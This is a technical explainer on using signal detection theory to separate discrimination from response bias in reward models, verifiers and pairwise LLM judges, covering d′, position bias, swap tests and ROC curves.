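# Separating discrimination from response bias in reward model errors

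## What are discrimination and response bias in a reward model?

A reward model rates a language model's responses. Developers use the ratings to train the language model, by making highly rated responses more likely, or to choose among several responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. The reward model replaces a slower and more expensive way of evaluating responses, usually a person's opinion or a careful check of each answer, and it is sometimes wrong.

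A reward model can be wrong for two reasons. It may be unable to tell good responses from bad ones, which is a failure of discrimination. Or it may favor one answer regardless of the responses' quality, which is response bias. For example, a checker may pass nearly everything, or a judge may tend to pick whichever response comes first. An error count combines the two, although they need different remedies. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of quality-control inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their response bias changes. Remedies for that change would fail if the inspectors had lost the ability to tell the items apart. Signal detection theory provides a way to measure discrimination and response bias separately.

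### Three kinds of reward model

A scalar reward model gives each response a numerical score without taking the alternatives as input. Developers typically build one by adding a layer with a single numerical output to a pretrained language model (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). They often train it with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. This loss treats the probability that one response beats the other as a function of the difference between their scores, and training raises the better response's score relative to the other's.

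A pairwise judge compares two responses in one prompt and selects one as better. It is usually a language model with written instructions, and it may explain its choice.

A verifier passes or fails a single response. Some are simple programs that compare a final answer with an answer key or run code against tests, and others are language models that read the whole solution. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, DeepSeek trained its reasoning models on maths and code problems with pass-or-fail rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

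The reward reaches the policy through a training algorithm. A common one is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy writes a group of responses, 64 of them in the original experiments. The reward model scores every response, and the algorithm turns each score rᵢ into an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

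Training then raises the probability of responses that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it, as *COPO* (2025) explains. Suppose a verifier passes two responses out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passed response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. If the verifier passes all eight or none, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the question then has no effect on the policy except through the term that keeps it close to a reference model.

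### Evidence and a criterion

Signal detection theory is easiest to understand with a verifier, which passes or fails a single response that is either correct or wrong. Two numbers completely describe the verifier's performance. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct responses it passes. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong responses it passes.

Signal detection theory assumes that each response produces some amount of evidence that it is correct, and that the verifier passes the response when this evidence exceeds a fixed level, called the criterion. The evidence is noisy, so a correct proof with an odd layout may produce little of it and a fluent wrong proof may produce a lot. Across many responses, the amount of evidence follows one bell curve for wrong responses and another, with a higher average, for correct ones, and the two curves overlap.

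Stanislaw and Todorov give a numerical example of the standard picture in which the left-hand curve is centred at 0, the right-hand curve is centred at 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the criterion is 0.5. Then 93.32% of the right-hand curve and 30.85% of the left-hand curve lie above the criterion. In a verifier, these would be the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, respectively. Moving the criterion left raises both rates, and moving it right lowers them. The pairs of rates for all possible criteria form the ROC curve. Raising the hit rate while lowering the false-alarm rate therefore requires the curves to overlap less.

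In practice we observe only the rates H and F, and we use the function z to recover the curves from them. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, z(p) is the point on the horizontal axis that has a share p of the curve's area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of 1, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets have z as a built-in function, such as NORM.S.INV in Excel.

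Now measure everything in standard deviations and call the criterion k. If the curve for correct responses has its centre at m₁, the share of it above k is the hit rate, and z(H) works out as m₁ − k. If the curve for wrong responses has its centre at m₀, then z(F) = m₀ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k and leaves the distance between the centres:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

This is discrimination, pronounced "d prime". It is 0 when the verifier cannot tell correct from wrong at all, and it grows as the curves separate. Averaging the two z values and reversing the sign gives the distance from the midpoint between the centres to the criterion:

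c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

When c is 0, the criterion is halfway between the means of the two distributions. A negative c means the verifier is lenient, and a positive c means it is strict. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, d′ is 2 and c is −0.5.

Authors define the criterion differently, which can confuse readers comparing papers. Some leave out the minus sign, and Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* measures the criterion from the centre of the left-hand curve. The sign of c also depends on which verdict counts as "yes". If a hit means flagging a wrong solution, c changes sign but d′ stays the same.

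### Two verifiers with the same accuracy

Consider two verifiers and a test set in which half of the responses are correct.

| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy on the balanced set | 75% | 75% |
| z(H) | 1.282 | 0.253 |
| z(F) | −0.253 | −1.282 |
| d′ | 1.535 | 1.535 |
| c | −0.51 | +0.51 |

The verifiers have the same accuracy and discriminate equally well, but accuracy doesn't show how differently they behave. The lenient one passes 65 of every 100 responses, and the strict one passes 35. Of the responses the lenient verifier passes, 69% are correct, compared with 86% for the strict one.

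The tie also depends on the share of responses in the test set that are correct. If only a fifth are correct, the lenient verifier is right 66% of the time and the strict one 84%. If four fifths are correct, the figures swap.

Accuracy can also suggest a difference in ability where there is none. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines two people in a memory test who must say whether they have seen each face before. One has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and the other has rates of 0.98 and 0.50. Their accuracy is 84% and 74%, but d′ is about 2 for both. Their accuracy differs because the second person is more willing to call a face "old".

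The best value of c depends on what the verifier is used for, so a nonzero c is not always a fault. Landy derives the best criterion from how common each kind of case is and how serious each kind of error is. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the c that maximises accuracy is the natural logarithm of (share wrong / share correct), divided by d′. For the verifiers in the table, this is about +0.9 on a set where a fifth of the responses are correct, so the strict verifier, at +0.51, would be a little too lenient.

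Real verifiers differ in both discrimination and response bias. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had language models check step-by-step maths solutions from ProcessBench, which have human labels for errors. At baseline, with reasoning switched off, Ministral-3-14B passed about 31% of the correct solutions and 3% of the wrong ones, while Qwen3.6-27B passed about 82% and 9%. The formulas above give Ministral a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of +1.2, and Qwen a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of +0.2.

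Averaged over correct and wrong solutions, Ministral is right 64% of the time and Qwen 86%. If Ministral kept its d′ but had a c of 0, the signal detection model predicts that it would be right about 75% of the time, so roughly half of the gap comes from strictness rather than ability. When the researchers read 50 of Ministral's objections to correct solutions, they judged 41 of them wrong, which suggests that its strictness mostly did not reflect a higher standard.

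### Where the theory came from and what it assumes

Signal detection theory grew out of statistical decision theory and engineering work on radar, where the problem was to tell an echo from noise. It took its modern form in papers published in 1954, and psychologists adopted it almost immediately to study human perception. Wixted traces the underlying idea, that a judgment is a kind of noisy measurement, to Gustav Fechner's 1860 work on sensation.

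Researchers have recently applied the same formulas to language models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses d′ and c to study when models act and when they hold back. Applying the formulas this way needs some care. In a language model that answers "yes" or "no", the evidence might correspond to the probability of "yes", but a program that matches strings against an answer key has nothing inside it that resembles a bell curve. Cacioli, in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), calls the mapping "functional, not literal", meaning that the theory is used to break performance into parts, not to describe how the model works.

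Using d′ to measure discrimination requires three assumptions: the evidence follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the two curves have the same spread, and the criterion stays fixed. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that if either assumption about the curves fails, d′ will change as the criterion moves, even though the overlap between the curves has not changed. They consider equal spread the more doubtful of the two. Testing it requires graded ratings, because a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can always be matched by two bell curves of equal spread if d′ and the criterion are chosen to fit.

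The third assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose a verifier behaves like the table's lenient verifier on algebra problems and like the strict one on geometry problems, and a test set has equal numbers of each kind of problem. Its overall hit rate is 0.75 and its false-alarm rate is 0.25. The formulas then give a c of 0, which hides the verifier's leniency on algebra and strictness on geometry, and a d′ of 1.35, which is lower than its d′ on either kind of problem.

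Criteria shift in practice. Landy cites experiments in which people's criteria drifted within a block of trials. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found a shift in language models too. The verifiers became more lenient when the context already contained a finished check and repair of another solution, and this happened in all 15 combinations of model and wording they tried. They detected no gain in discrimination, although their test for a gain was only half as sensitive as their test for the shift.

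A verifier that passes no wrong response in a test has a false-alarm rate of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity, so the rates need correcting before d′ and c can be calculated. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to each total, before computing the rates. *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, which applies d′ and c to an artificial vision model, instead limits the rates to between 0.01 and 0.99. With small test sets, the choice of correction can noticeably change d′, so a very high value from a few dozen responses may be unreliable.

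### The forms that response bias takes

In a verifier, response bias is a criterion that is too low or too high for the task. Lowering the criterion by half a unit has the same effect on the verdicts as keeping it fixed and adding half a unit to the evidence for every response. Response bias can therefore also be described as an amount added to the evidence that is unrelated to quality, and this description also applies to reward models that don't produce pass-or-fail verdicts.

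In a pairwise judge, response bias is a bonus added to the evidence for the response in one slot of the prompt. Pan and colleagues list this position bias among the known weaknesses of AI-generated feedback. The bias, b, is in the same units as d′, and a positive b favours the first slot. For example, a judge might pick the first response in 90% of the pairs where the first is better and in 40% of the pairs where the second is better. If the better response is equally often in either slot, the judge is right 75% of the time, like the two verifiers, and picks the first slot 65% of the time.

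Response bias in a scalar reward model is a score offset, an amount added to scores that does not reflect quality. It is not a misplaced criterion, because the model scores each response separately and gives no verdict. The offset may be the same for every response, shared by all responses to one prompt, or tied to a feature such as length. Its effect depends on how the scores are used. If developers turn scores into pass or fail with a fixed cut-off, adding half a unit to every score makes the model a more lenient verifier. If they only compare two scores for the same prompt, this constant offset cancels out, but a bonus for length cancels only if both responses are equally long.

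## How can the two be measured separately when a judge compares pairs?

A pairwise judge compares two responses, so its verdict depends on two noisy pieces of evidence. Psychologists call this task a two-alternative forced choice, and they often prefer it to yes-or-no questions because it removes any bias towards answering "yes". But people can still be biased towards one of the two positions, and Landy notes that they often are. As with a verifier, two rates are enough to separate this bias from discrimination.

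### The two-alternative model

Suppose that each response gives the judge noisy evidence of its quality. The noise for each response has a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence for the better response is higher by d′ on average. The judge subtracts the evidence for the second response from the evidence for the first and adds the position bias b. It picks the first response if the result is above zero and the second otherwise.

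The difference in evidence averages d′ when the better response comes first and −d′ when it comes second. Both pieces of evidence contribute noise, so the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. Let H be the share of "first" answers when the first response is better, and F the share of "first" answers when the second is better. Then:

z(H) = (d′ + b) / √2

z(F) = (−d′ + b) / √2

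Subtracting one equation from the other removes b, and adding them removes d′:

d′ = [z(H) − z(F)] / √2

b = [z(H) + z(F)] / √2

Without the bias, the judge would be right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and gives the share of the bell curve to the left of a point. A d′ of 1 corresponds to about 76% correct, and a d′ of 2 to 92%. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) also calculate the first figure in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*.

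The √2 matters when comparing judges with verifiers. The lenient verifier described earlier, with rates of 0.9 and 0.4, has a d′ of 1.53, but a pairwise judge with the same two rates has a d′ of 1.09. Seeing both responses makes the task easier, so the judge needs less discrimination to reach those rates. This conversion assumes that a model evaluates a response the same way in both tasks, which may be false. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, d′ from single answers and d′ from four-option questions differed by 1.9 units on average.

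The model also assumes that the judge evaluates responses equally well in both positions. Two rates are not enough to test this assumption, just as they are not enough to test whether a verifier's two curves have equal spread. Landy reports that people often detect a signal better in one position than in the other.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

Judge A is right 70% of the time whether the better response comes first or second. Judge B is right 95% of the time when the better response comes first and 45% when it comes second.

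| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the better response is first | 70% | 95% |
| Correct when the better response is second | 70% | 45% |
| Average accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| H | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| d′ | 0.74 | 1.07 |
| b | 0 | 1.25 |
| Accuracy without the bias | 70% | 78% |

Judge B discriminates better, but its bonus for the first slot is larger than its d′, so it picks the worse response more than half the time when the better one comes second. Removing the bias would raise judge B's accuracy to about 78% and leave judge A's at 70%. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would see no reason to prefer either judge, and might pay to train judge B to recognise quality when correcting its bias would be cheaper.

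A judge's accuracy also depends on the order of the responses in the test set. Judge B would score 95% if the better response always came first, but below 50% if it always came second.

### What swapping the order reveals

Suppose a judge sees each pair once and picks the first response 60% of the time. It may favour the first slot, or the better responses may have been in the first slot more often. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, decline to compare their estimates of position bias with earlier published results because the earlier models were shown each pair in only one order. Randomising the order balances response quality across the slots on average. A swap test, which presents each pair in both orders, balances it exactly and also shows whether the judge's choice on each pair changes with the order.

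In a swap test, the judge sees a pair in both orders. If it must pick a winner, it picks either the same response both times, which is consistent, or the same slot both times, which is inconsistent. Researchers often treat the share of inconsistent pairs as a measure of position bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) does this for three judges, with shares between 25% and 76%, and *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) for four judges, with shares between 24% and 53%.

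However, random noise also causes inconsistency. If the noise is independent across calls, judge A, which has no position bias, will pick the first slot twice in 0.70 × 0.30 = 21% of pairs and the second slot twice in another 21%, so 42% of its pairs are inconsistent. Judge B will pick the first slot twice in 52.25% of pairs and the second slot twice in 2.25%, for a total of 54.5%. The totals are not very different, but judge A's inconsistent pairs split evenly between the slots, while nearly all of judge B's go to the first.

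A developer can find the direction of a judge's bias without labels showing which response is better, by taking the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first slot both times and subtracting the share in which it picks the second slot both times. The difference is 0 for judge A and 50 percentage points for judge B, and it always equals H + F − 1. Labels are needed only to calculate d′ and to express b in the same units.

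Noise alone can also produce only a limited amount of inconsistency. If order has no effect, a judge that must choose a winner can be inconsistent in at most half of all pairs, and one that may also declare a tie can be inconsistent in at most two thirds. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports 76% inconsistency for Llama3-8B-Instruct, which must therefore involve an order effect. The 25% it reports for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite could in principle be noise.

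Repeating a comparison with the responses in the same order measures the noise directly. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of all the judges, with a test-retest score of 0.992, but also one of the largest position biases, so its inconsistency under swapping can hardly be random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) put the same comparisons to two older OpenAI models 50 times each and found that 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. Because the order varied at random between repeats, this figure mixes noise with the effect of order.

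Denney and DiGiuseppe ran both kinds of test on JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer in a fixed list instead of writing text. When they repeated the request unchanged, the winner changed in 1.4% of comparisons. When they swapped the order, it changed in 8.8% of pairs in one set of survey answers and 8.5% in another. Most of the changes after a swap therefore seem to come from order rather than randomness. The average bias was still small, at about 3.6 percentage points towards the second slot in one set and almost nothing in the other. The direction of the bias apparently varied from pair to pair, so the biases largely cancelled out.

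H and F do not reveal biases that cancel in this way. A judge might behave like judge B on half of the pairs and favour the second slot just as strongly on the other half. Its overall H would be 0.70 and its F 0.30, the same as judge A's, so the formulas would give a d′ of 0.74 and a b of 0. Both values would be wrong for every pair. Comparing repeats with swaps would expose the problem. Judge A changes its verdict in 42% of pairs whether or not the order changes. The mixed judge does so in about 30% of pairs when the order stays the same and in 54.5% when it is reversed.

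### Log-odds instead of verdicts

A verdict records which response won, but not by how much. Many language models also return the probability p of the answer "first". Its log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], express the preference on a scale with no upper or lower limit, where 0 means undecided.

Suppose the judge has a preference q for a certain response and a slot effect s in favour of whichever response comes first, both measured in log-odds. The log-odds that the judge picks the first slot are q + s when that response is first and −q + s after the swap, so s is half their sum and q is half their difference. For example, if the judge picks the first slot with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.85, so s is 0.68 and q is 1.52. Without the slot effect, the judge would prefer the response with a probability of 82%. Because the same response won in both orders,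 a swap test that compared only the verdicts would have missed the slot effect.

*DIAL* (2026) builds a judge model of this form, with a separate slot effect for each judge, and notes that averaging the two probabilities gives a different result from removing the slot effect. In the example, the average is 80%. The gap is larger for judge B, whose accuracy averages 70% over the two orders but would be 78% without the bias. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) applies the same sum and difference to verdicts on a five-step scale, so the method also works for judges that return no probabilities but can rate how clearly one response wins.

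These finer readings are most useful for pairs that are not close. JEV's winner changed in 11% of the pairs where it gave its choice a probability between 50% and 70%, but in none of the 12,103 pairs where that probability was above 95%. The number of changed verdicts therefore depends heavily on how many close pairs the test set contains.

The probabilities must be read at the point where the judge gives its verdict. Reading them from the first token (word or piece of a word) of its answer takes little compute, but the answer may start with reasoning instead. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 comparisons in which small Qwen3 models would not have opened with a verdict in both orders. Taking whichever verdict was more probable at the first token gave inconsistent results in 89.7% of them when the responses were swapped, compared with 47.5%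 when the models wrote out their answers. In 827 of the 829 inconsistent pairs, the first-token method chose whichever response was shown first.

In seven of the ten combinations of model, test set and answer labels, accuracy differed by less than a point between the two methods. A developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed that the bias measurement was wrong.

Denney and DiGiuseppe report that Anthropic returns no probabilities, and that OpenAI returns none when GPT-6 Luna reasons before answering. The alternative is to ask the same question many times in each order and count the answers.

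### The Judge Datasheet study

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Judge Datasheet, a set of tests that treats a judge as a measuring instrument with several separate properties. The researchers applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, which all have downloadable weights. The judges could always declare a tie.

In one test, the two responses in each pair were empty, contained only spaces, or were identical, so any preference the judge expressed was false. The researchers call the rate of such preferences "dark current", after the current a light sensor produces in darkness.

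In another test, the researchers listed five required elements for each of ten tasks and wrote a series of responses, each keeping the elements of the previous one and adding one more. In any pair, the response with more elements was therefore better by construction. The responses had similar lengths, so judges could not succeed by choosing the longer one. The test included 50 pairs with a gap of one element and 10 with a gap of five, and judges saw every pair in both orders.

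For the remaining test, the researchers wrote 60 pairs in which both responses contained the same elements in different words. A judge that prefers one response may be reacting to its wording or to its slot (first or second), and swapping the order distinguishes the two. The preference is content-stable if the judge picks the same response in both orders and slot-driven if it picks the same slot.

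| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing to compare:** picks a winner | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| **Gap of one element:** picks the better response | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| **Gap of five elements:** picks the better response | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Equal quality:** picks a winner, share of calls | 100% | 99% | 26% |
| Same response in both orders, share of pairs | 3% | 45% | 0% |
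| Same slot in both orders, share of pairs | 97% | 53% | 8% |
| A winner in one order and a tie in the other | 0% | 2% | 35% |
| A tie in both orders | 0% | 0% | 57% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B both picked a winner almost every time when the responses were equally good. Only splitting the results by order shows that they behaved differently. Llama chose the same slot in both orders in 58 of 60 pairs, which noise alone could not produce. Qwen2.5-14B's results are harder to interpret. It chose the same response in 45% of pairs and the same slot in 53%, which Usami and colleagues describe as a mixture of stable and positional preferences. But a judge that chose at random on every call would produce similar figures, with about half of the pairs in each group. Repeating the calls without swapping the order would show whether the 45% reflects a stable preference for certain wordings.

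The study does not report which slot Llama preferred or its accuracy in each order, so H, F and b remain unknown. Llama's 61% on the smallest gap is not, by itself, evidence of poor discrimination, because a fairly capable judge with a very large position bias could also score that low. Suppose Llama always leaned towards the same slot and the noise was independent on every call. The two-alternative model then gives a position bias of about 3, and 61% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9, which would be enough for 91% accuracy without the bias. This estimate is rough, because a few pairs more or fewer among the 58 would change it considerably, and it does not apply if Llama's preferred slot varied from pair to pair.

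### Ties and the strict prompt

Usami and colleagues also tested a stricter prompt, which told Qwen2.5-32B to declare a tie whenever two responses differed only in wording, style, fluency or length. False preferences between equally good responses fell from 26% of calls to zero. With a gap of one element, however, the judge picked the better response in 50% of calls, down from 94%. Ties rose from 6% to 50%, and the judge never picked the worse response under either prompt. With a gap of five elements, it was still right every time.

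García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, describe a model with two boundaries, one above zero and one below, instead of a single one. The judge picks the first response if the difference in evidence is above the upper boundary, picks the second if it is below the lower boundary, and declares a tie in between. If the boundaries are not equally far from zero, the judge has a position bias. A stricter prompt moves both boundaries outwards, which turns weak preferences, correct or not, into ties.

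Usami and colleagues conclude that prompting shifts the criterion but not the resolution, their word for discrimination. Their data are consistent with this but don't establish it. When the judge picked a winner on the ladder, it was already right 100% of the time under the original prompt, so this measure could not improve. The researchers also acknowledge that two prompts are too few for an ROC curve.

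The equal-quality pairs allow a rough check. If the boundaries are equally far from zero, the original prompt's figures imply a d′ of about 3.8 for a gap of one element. Under the strict prompt, the judge expressed no false preferences in 120 calls, so d′ could be anything from about 3 upwards. The results are therefore consistent with either a moderate loss of discrimination or a gain.

Leaving out ties is risky for the same reason. Qwen2.5-32B is always right when it doesn't declare a tie, whichever prompt it gets, but with the strict prompt it misses half of the small differences. It is better to keep all three answers ("first", "second" and "tie") and estimate d′ twice, once by counting "first" against the other two and once by counting "second" against the other two. The two estimates should agree if the two-boundary model is right.

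Banning ties does not solve the problem, because an undecided judge then has to guess. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana object to forced choices because they mix people's guessing habits with what they perceive. A judge that always guesses "first" when undecided gives the same verdicts as one with a position bias. The forced first-token readings that Villuri and colleagues studied are an extreme example.

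### Perfect scores, sample size and labels

A judge that is always right in a test has an H of 1 and an F of 0, which makes d′ infinite. Adding half an answer to each count, as for verifiers, keeps d′ finite, but the result depends mainly on the size of the test. Usami and colleagues report a d′ of 3.38 at the largest gap for all three judges, which is what the correction produces for ten correct answers out of ten in each order. Dividing by √2 reduces it to 2.39. Qwen2.5-14B was also perfect at the smallest gap, where it had 50 pairs in each order, and the same calculation gives 3.30. This figure is higher because there were more pairs, not because the judge finds small differences easier to see. When a judge makes no mistakes, the pairs are too easy to measure its d′.

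Even away from these extremes, d′ requires a lot of data. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* uses a standard formula for its variance, which for pairwise choices is:

variance of d′ = H(1 − H) / (2N₁h₁²) + F(1 − F) / (2N₂h₂²)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of pairs with the better response first and second, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the bell curve at z(H) and z(F). With 100 pairs in each order, judge A's d′ is 0.74 ± 0.26 and judge B's is 1.07 ± 0.34, at 95% confidence. The difference could easily be due to chance, and detecting it four times out of five would take roughly 340 pairs in each order. Position bias is much easier to detect, since judge B's b is 1.25 ± 0.34 with only 100 pairs in each order.

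The rarest answers limit precision most. *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* (Kornbrot, 2005) describes a version of the theory that uses log-odds in place of z. The variance of the difference between the log-odds of H and F is the sum of the reciprocals of the four answer counts. For judge B these counts are 95, 5, 55 and 45, and four fifths of the total comes from the five mistakes made when the better response was first.

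Both formulas treat the judge's answers as independent, but a swap test uses every pair twice. Resampling whole pairs at random, keeping both orders together, gives more reliable margins of error.

Finally, d′ depends on the accuracy of the labels for which response is better. Suppose a random tenth of the labels are wrong. Judge B's H falls from 0.95 to 0.91 and its F rises from 0.55 to 0.59, so its d′ drops from 1.07 to 0.79 and its b from 1.25 to 1.11. Even a perfect judge would appear to have a d′ of only 1.8. If the labels come from another model, the errors may not be random, and a judge can score well by sharing that model's preferences. Gondara and colleagues took their labels from GPT-4 and therefore report agreement with GPT-4 instead of accuracy. The quality ladder avoids this problem because its labels follow from how the researchers wrote the responses, but it only measures whether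 a judge notices missing items on a checklist.

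## What does an ROC curve of a preference model show?

A d′ calculated from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate describes a reward model at a single criterion, and it relies on bell curves of equal spread. If the model gives graded scores, developers can plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold to get a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They often do this for preference models, which are reward models trained on comparisons between responses. Landy explains that discrimination determines which curve a model lies on, and bias determines its position along that curve.

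### Building a curve from six scores

A scalar reward model might give three correct responses scores of 3.1, 2.0 and 0.9, and three wrong ones 2.4, 0.5 and −0.3. If the threshold starts so high that no response passes and then drops past one score at a time, each correct response that passes raises the hit rate H by a third, and each wrong one raises the false-alarm rate F by a third.

| Threshold just below | Newly passing response | F | H |
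|---|---|---|---|
| (above all scores) | none | 0 | 0 |
| 3.1 | correct | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2.4 | wrong | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2.0 | correct | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.9 | correct | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | wrong | 2/3 | 1 |
| −0.3 | wrong | 1 | 1 |

With F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis, these points form a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. A perfect model's curve would go straight up to the top left corner and then right. A model with random scores would follow the diagonal on average. This staircase moves right three times, at heights of 1/3, 1 and 1, so the area under the curve (AUC) is (1/3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 7/9, or 0.78.

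Adding 1 to every score keeps the responses in the same order, so the curve and its area stay the same. But the results at a fixed threshold of 1 change. Before the addition, the model passed two of the three correct responses and one wrong one, at the point (1/3, 2/3). Afterward, it passes all three correct responses and two wrong ones, at the point (2/3, 1). The offset makes the model a more lenient verifier without changing its ability to rank responses.

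### The area theorem

Each time the staircase moves right past a wrong response, its height is the share of correct responses that score higher than that wrong one. The area under the staircase is the average of these heights, so it equals the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong response in which the correct response scores higher. In the example, 3.1 is higher than all three wrong scores, and 2.0 and 0.9 are each higher than two, so the correct response scores higher in seven of the nine pairs.

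According to the area theorem, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is therefore the accuracy of an unbiased chooser that sees one correct and one wrong response and picks the one with the higher score. Landy derives the theorem by adding up thin rectangles under a smooth curve, and the argument works for score distributions of any shape.

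If the distributions are bell curves of equal spread, AUC equals Φ(d′/√2). The lenient and strict verifiers in the first section both have a d′ of 1.535, so they could be one scoring model with two thresholds and an AUC of 0.86. Their verdicts alone would not reveal the model's ROC curve. Treating "pass" as a score of 1 and "fail" as 0 gives an AUC of (1 + H − F)/2, which is only 0.75 for both verifiers and changes with the criterion. Landy describes a better method, asking for confidence on a five-step scale. Each of the four boundaries between steps then serves as a threshold and gives one point on the curve.

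### When benchmark accuracy is an AUC

Reward model benchmarks often report how frequently a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. For a scalar reward model, this accuracy is the area under an ROC curve (AUC) if each pair is a random draw of one correct and one wrong response. The order of the responses does not affect the result, because the model scores each one separately.

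Many benchmarks use curated pairs instead. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) produced some of the wrong responses by instructing a model to make subtle factual errors, and others by slightly rewriting the prompt so that the answer missed the point. They kept a factuality response only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. Accuracy on such a set measures discrimination between those particular responses. The mistakes a policy makes during training may be easier or harder to recognise.

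A pairwise judge with a position bias is still a biased chooser even if the benchmark shows every pair in both orders. Judge B in the previous section, for example, averaged 70% instead of 78%.

RewardBench 2 also uses a different format. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and in five of them the model must give the highest score to one correct response among four. Random guessing scores 25%. If every response's evidence has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of success is:

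P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)³ dx

Here x is the evidence for the correct response, φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ(x)³ is the probability that all three wrong responses have less evidence. With M responses the exponent is M − 1. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, solved the equation numerically for d′. Their values let readers convert a four-way score into the accuracy expected on pairs.

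| Correct among four | d′ | Expected accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.84 | 72% |
| 70% | 1.49 | 85% |
| 80% | 1.89 | 91% |
| 90% | 2.45 | 96% |

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. The change of format alone would account for 11 of those points for a model that was right on 91% of pairs. The best reward model in their comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 66.3% on following precise instructions. That score corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4 and 83% of pairs, so it is better than it looks next to typical pair accuracies.

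The conversion is approximate, because discrimination varies between prompts and wrong responses to the same prompt may share a flaw. It also assumes that the order of the responses doesn't affect the model's choice. This holds for scalar reward models, but it may not hold for language-model judges that compare all four responses in one prompt. Malik and colleagues tried both this method and separate ratings, and reported whichever worked better for each judge. If a judge compared all four responses together, we can't tell from its accuracy alone whether position bias caused some of its errors.

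The remaining domain, Ties, has prompts with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the Ties score requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one, which means an AUC of 1 on that prompt. The rest compares the gap between correct and wrong answers with the spread among the correct ones. An ROC curve cannot show how these two compare, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

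### The curve of a pairwise judge

The ROC curve of a pairwise judge has to be built from pairs, because the judge does not score single responses. For each pair, the answer counts as "first" if the judge's log-odds for "first" exceed a threshold t. H is the share of "first" answers when the first response is better, and F is the share when the second is better. Lowering t traces the curve, and t = 0 gives the judge's verdicts. A judge that grades its preference on a five-step scale instead of returning probabilities gives four points on the curve.

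A constant position bias adds the same amount to the log-odds of every pair. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold t, so it moves the judge to a different point on the same curve. Judge B, with an H of 0.95 and an F of 0.55, is on the same curve as an unbiased judge with an H of 0.78 and an F of 0.22. Raising t by the amount of the bias would move judge B to that point.

A bias that varies from pair to pair lowers the curve, because no single threshold can correct it. The previous section described a mixed judge, which behaves like judge B on half of the pairs and favours the second slot equally strongly on the rest. Under the two-alternative model, judge B's AUC is 0.86 and the mixed judge's is 0.78, although both discriminate equally well within each half. A low AUC can therefore result from a varying bias as well as from poor discrimination.

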